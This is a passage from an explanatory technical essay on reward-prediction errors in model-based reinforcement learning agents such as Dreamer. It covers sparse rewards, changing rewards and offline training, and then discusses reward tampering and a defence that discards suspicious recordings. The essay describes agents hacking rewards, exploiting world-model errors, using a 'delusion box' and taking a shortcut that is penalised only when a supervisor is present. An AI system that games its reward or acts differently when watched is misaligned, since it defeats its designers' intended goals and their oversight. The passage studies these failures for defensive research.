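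Now suppose the head underestimates B, predicting 0 with the same weight when the real reward is 1.5. After $n$ visits the prediction is $1.5n/(10+n)$, which first exceeds 1.0 at the 21st visit. Meanwhile the actor has learned in imagination to pick A. If it still tries B once in 100 episodes, 21 visits take about 2,100 episodes, and the wait grows as the actor tries B less often.

| Situation | Recorded reward for B | Prediction for B after n visits | Visits until the head ranks A and B correctly |
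|---|---|---|---|
| The head overrates B | 0 | 15/(10+n) | 6, which the actor soon makes |
| The head underrates B | 1.5 | 1.5n/(10+n) | 21, which the actor rarely makes |
| B tampers with the reward signal | 1.5, though the intended outcome is worth 0 | 1.5 | No number is enough |
| The head overrates B and training is offline | None | 1.5 | The actor makes none |

An actor that pursues predicted reward tests predictions that are too high but not those that are too low. This supports the ordinary-error view, because the errors that lead to model exploitation are the ones that online training corrects fastest. But those errors won't necessarily run out. In a large environment, the reward head may overrate new states as fast as the actor disproves its old overestimates.

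Tampering escapes correction because the recorded label agrees with the prediction, so more visits only make the head more certain.

### Recorded rewards that the head still misses

The averaging model assumes that the head learns from every reward the agent records. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's head often failed to do so in tasks with sparse rewards, which arrive at only a few steps of an episode. One such task was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement. The head failed to predict most of these rewards.

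One suspected cause of the missed rewards is the squared-error loss. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 10. A reward head that predicts it at step 9 is wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2, while a head that predicts no reward has an error of only 1. When the agent's camera can't show exactly when a block touches a bin, predicting no reward is safer.

This explanation is incomplete. A reward head that can't tell which of three steps will bring the reward can lower its error further, to 2/3, by predicting 1/3 at each step. DreamerV3 also replaced the squared error with a different regression. Part of the problem is that rewards are rare. When the researchers made half the training sequences contain a sparse reward, the agent did better on a simulated robot desk task, but it still learned more slowly than with their own remedy.

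Whatever the cause, the actors' behaviour matched the faulty predictions. On the robot desk, where the agent had to complete three tasks in order, the reward head didn't reliably detect completion of the second, and the policy got stuck after the first. In an earthmoving simulation, the reward head missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the policy often dropped them outside it. The agents' recordings contained real rewards for both events, but the actor could not practise getting a reward that its model did not predict.

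The remedy spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before the program stores it, keeping the total the same. The reward head is then penalized only slightly if its timing is off by a few steps. With this change, the head predicted rewards better in Crafter for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents ever reached. Performance also rose on the robot desk, the earthmoving task and a robot hand task, over three runs each.

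In Crafter itself, however, the two versions that spread a reward both forwards and backwards in time scored worse than the unmodified agent. Lee and colleagues believe these versions caused more false positives because they train the reward head to predict a reward before the event that earns it. An actor could then collect predicted reward in imagination by coming close to an achievement without ever completing it. So a head that detects more of the real rewards can still lead to a worse actor.

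Lee and colleagues used the 2023 version of DreamerV3, whose critic learned only from predicted rewards. The revised version also trains its critic on recorded rewards, which gives a reward that the world model fails to predict another way to influence the actor.

### When the environment's rewards change

Old recordings can also keep a prediction from updating after the environment has changed. Yi Wan and colleagues tested this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, using a set-up that Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2020. At first, goal 1 gives a reward of 4 and goal 2 gives a reward of 2, and the agent trains from starting points everywhere. Then goal 1's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only from starting points in a small zone around goal 1 that it can enter but not leave. The researchers test it from everywhere, so it has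 to work out that it should now head for goal 2 from places it has not recently visited.

The researchers tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet on a simulated two-jointed arm that the agents observed through a camera. Both agents came close to the best possible return before the change, and neither adapted after it. The reward head still predicted too much reward for goal 1. When the researchers replaced the recordings with 50 episodes of random play at the moment of the change, the prediction for goal 1 became correct, but the head no longer predicted the rewards correctly everywhere else.

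The first failure follows from the averaging in the two-option example. If a share $f$ of the recordings of goal 1 dates from before the change, a head that averages its labels predicts

$$4f + 1\,(1-f) = 1 + 3f$$

The predicted reward for goal 1 stays above goal 2's reward of 2 until fewer than a third of the recordings are old. In a later experiment with the same arm, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for goal 1 at the end of this stage, which is what an equal mix of old and new recordings would give.

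PlaNet has no actor that could have kept an old habit, so its failure must come from the model or the search. Both agents still did poorly when they could train from everywhere again with the old recordings kept, and DreamerV2 still overrated goal 1.

Experiments with three simpler agents, which stored their models as tables, showed that a correct reward prediction is also not enough by itself. All three did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. It predicted one step at a time and used the model to update the value of states picked at random. Another updated only the state it was in, so what it learned about goal 1 never changed the values of states outside the zone. A model-free agent that kept going to goal 1 for a reward of 1 did better than the two that failed to adapt, which mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

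Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, fixed the problem by changing which recordings the agent discards. Normally, when the store is full, the agent discards the oldest recording. In their version, each new recording replaces the oldest one from its own neighbourhood. A network defines these neighbourhoods by learning from random play to place situations close together if one action leads from one to the other. New recordings of goal 1 then replace old recordings of goal 1, while those of goal 2 stay.

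For DreamerV2, which trains on whole sequences, the old sequences were kept but their outdated rewards were blanked out, so the reward head no longer learned from those rewards. The predicted reward for goal 1 fell to about 1, and over ten runs both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return after the reward changed. A small ordinary replay buffer also brought the prediction for goal 1 down to about 1, but the reward head then forgot goal 2 completely.

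Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out limits to the fix. In the tests, only the rewards changed, random play was enough to explore the environment, and the arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a goal. Another approach changes how the agent samples its recordings. Dreamer normally samples uniformly, but *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) reports that DreamerV2 did better on a suite of control tasks with a different sampling scheme, over six runs per method.

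These tests are three or four years old, and Dreamer has gone through two generations since, so their numbers don't describe current agents. The averaging would still occur in any agent that trains its reward head on old and new recordings without distinguishing them. Nijjer's reward heads, trained on all the old recordings, remembered old tasks almost perfectly, but the rewards in those tasks never changed. If they had, keeping all those recordings would have made the heads slower to learn the new rewards.

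### Training with no new recordings

Offline training removes the correction, so $n$ stays at 0. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 in three phases. The world model first learned to predict Minecraft video, then learned from the recorded games to predict the players' next actions and rewards. In the last phase, the policy practised in imagined rollouts that began from recorded moments, and only the policy and the value estimate changed. The reward head was therefore fixed before the policy began training to maximise its predictions, and no results from the real game could correct it.

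Two features of the design limit the damage from errors that nobody will correct. The first is that the network can't use the description of the current task to predict the next frame, although the policy and reward heads receive it. If it could, the model might learn from the recordings that players looking for a diamond tend to find one, and then imagine diamonds whenever the policy was asked for them.

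The other is the behaviour prior, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after imitating the players. Training adds a penalty for departing from this copy, equal to 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The two-option example shows how strong the penalty is. Suppose B always scores above the value estimate and A always below, and half of all the imagined steps in the batch score above it. Setting the gradient of Dreamer 4's policy loss to zero gives

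$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{2/0.3} \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p$ is the trained policy's probability of picking B and $p_0$ is the frozen copy's. Training can multiply the odds of picking B by at most about 790. If the copy picks B 1 percent of the time, the policy ends up picking it 89 percent of the time. If the copy picks it once in 10,000 times, the policy stops at about 7 percent.

The limit doesn't depend on how much the reward head overrates B, because the loss uses only the sign of the difference. It also doesn't depend on whether the head is wrong, so the prior restricts a good new strategy as much as a mistaken one. The prior works best against actions that players almost never took, where the reward head has the least evidence, and does little about errors on actions they took occasionally.

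Even so, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from offline data alone. An actor can evidently learn a great deal that works in the real game without ever checking the model's predictions there. WoVR, the robot method, updates its video model once partway through training, which places it between Dreamer 4 and a fully online agent.

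Tharwat and colleagues reached different answers for two world models on whether each was good enough for training in imagination. For a simulated tabletop scene and a real robot arm, they used a model trained on the robot's own play. Their steering module was trained in imagination, without corrections from the robot, against a learned classifier that detected whether an imagined state completed the task. On the real arm, the original policy succeeded in 50 to 55 percent of attempts at three tasks, and training in imagination raised this by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. Each success rate was measured over 20 attempts.

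For eight other simulated tasks they used A2World, a large model pretrained on 2.1 million robot recordings but never on those tasks. There they trained no reward model at all, on the grounds that A2World was not accurate enough for a policy to be optimized inside it. They based this on a test that involved no reward. They took real demonstrations, had A2World replay the same actions from the same opening scenes, and trained one policy to imitate the real recordings and another to imitate the replays. The table shows success rates in percent:

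| Tasks | Imitating real recordings | Imitating A2World's replays |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (seen in A2World's training) | 74.5 | 70.3 |
| Object (seen) | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Goal (seen) | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Long (seen) | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| The eight new tasks | 74.9 | 19.6 |

A reward model would have had to score states that those actions would not produce on the real robot. Tharwat and colleagues concluded that a policy optimized in A2World would exploit the model's errors, so they trained in the environment with the benchmark's own success signal instead. Their forecast is reasonable, but they didn't run the experiment that would confirm it. The test is also easier than optimization because it replays actions that people chose, while a policy in training searches for actions that score well.

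Like Dreamer 4, their method keeps the policy near its original behaviour when it trains in imagination. They compared two strengths of this constraint on one task. The policy trained with the weaker one, a tenth as strong, did worse in the real test environment, and they list exploitation of the world model and reward hacking among the possible results of a weak constraint. They removed the constraint when training in the environment, reasoning that a real reward leaves nothing to exploit. That reasoning holds only if the environment reward measures the intended outcome.

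### When the recorded reward is wrong

When rewards have been tampered with, new recordings make the problem worse, so a defence has to stop the agent from learning from some of them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements such a defence using current-RF optimization, which means judging the future by the present reward function. The agent learns a reward model and a value function. When a new recording's reward differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains them for a while, one with the recording and one without it. It then scores both resulting policies with its present reward model and value function, and discards the recording if including it led to a lower score.

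Suppose the agent has learned from accurate recordings that A gives a reward of 1.0 and B gives 0. B then starts to tamper with the reward signal, so the agent records 1.5 when it chooses B. If its earlier prediction had the weight of ten recordings, an ordinary agent would rank B above A after 21 of these false recordings. The cautious agent foresees at the first one that learning from it would lead to choosing B. Its current model predicts a reward of 0 for choosing B and 1.0 for choosing A, so it discards the recording.

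But if B had really become valuable, the recording would look exactly the same, and the agent would discard that too. The formal guarantee reflects this. The check always rejects a recording that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the agent's estimate of a policy's return, and with exact dynamics it satisfies

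$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^m \varepsilon_Q$$

where $m$ is the number of steps in a scoring rollout, and $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function, measured against the intended reward. With the settings for the small grid tasks, a discount of 0.95 and 30 steps, the reward model's error counts about 15.7 times and the value function's about 0.2 times. An agent that wrongly believes B is worth 0 has too large an $\varepsilon$ for the guarantee to say anything about B.

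Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In one gridworld, a switch raises the recorded reward for rocks to +10, although the designers still prefer diamonds. A simulated robot arm gets a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if it were pressing a hidden button. The standard agents learned to hack the reward. The cautious agents never saw the intended reward, but they ended with about the same true performance as agents trained on it.

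The check did not reliably prevent hacking when it compared policies before and after a single training step instead of forecasting thousands of steps ahead. By the time the policy changes, the reward model and value function have already been trained on the bad recordings, so they score the new policy highly. Dreamer's actor also changes only after its reward head or critic has changed, so a check on the actor alone would probably come too late.

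The method needs initial data that are free of reward hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers pretrained the agents in versions with the hack removed, and for the robots they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonus. In the one gridworld where they varied the amount of pretraining, the agent hacked like the standard one without any, and 300 steps were enough for all ten runs to avoid the hack. If the initial data already contain a badly chosen reward, such as points for collecting boosts in a boat race, the agent learns to value it and the check lets it through.

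The check also needs a way to predict what its policies would do. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent has to water tomatoes that dry out at random. Stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, so the bucket is the kind of delusion box in which the agent's own view determines its reward. The check worked there only because the researchers supplied a "non-delusional" transition model, which kept track of the real tomatoes. They compare it to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is.

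An agent like Dreamer has to learn its world model from its own observations. After a few visits to the bucket, the model would predict a screen full of watered tomatoes, and the reward head would score it highly. The bucket would then pass the check unless the agent's memory had kept a record that the tomatoes were really dry. The researchers also used the true dynamics for scoring in the other six tasks. They tried a learned model in one gridworld, where it worked just as well, but the hack there didn't deceive the agent's senses.

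These agents were all model-free learners, DDQN in the gridworlds and TD3 on the robots, so none of them trained in imagination. They learned directly from recorded steps and used predicted rewards only for the check. Applying the check to Dreamer would mean retraining a reward head, critic and actor twice for each suspicious recording. Even for the simpler robot learners, the check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

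One of their comparisons comes closer to Dreamer's situation. They froze the reward model after pretraining, dropped the check, and trained the policy on the frozen model's predictions, so no tampered reward could reach it. This method matched the agents trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a gridworld where a shortcut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present, because the frozen model had not captured the intended reward there. In one of the ten runs with a four-legged robot, the policy found errors in the frozen model and drove its predicted return far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. Because the model was frozen, it was never trained on the recordings that would have corrected it.
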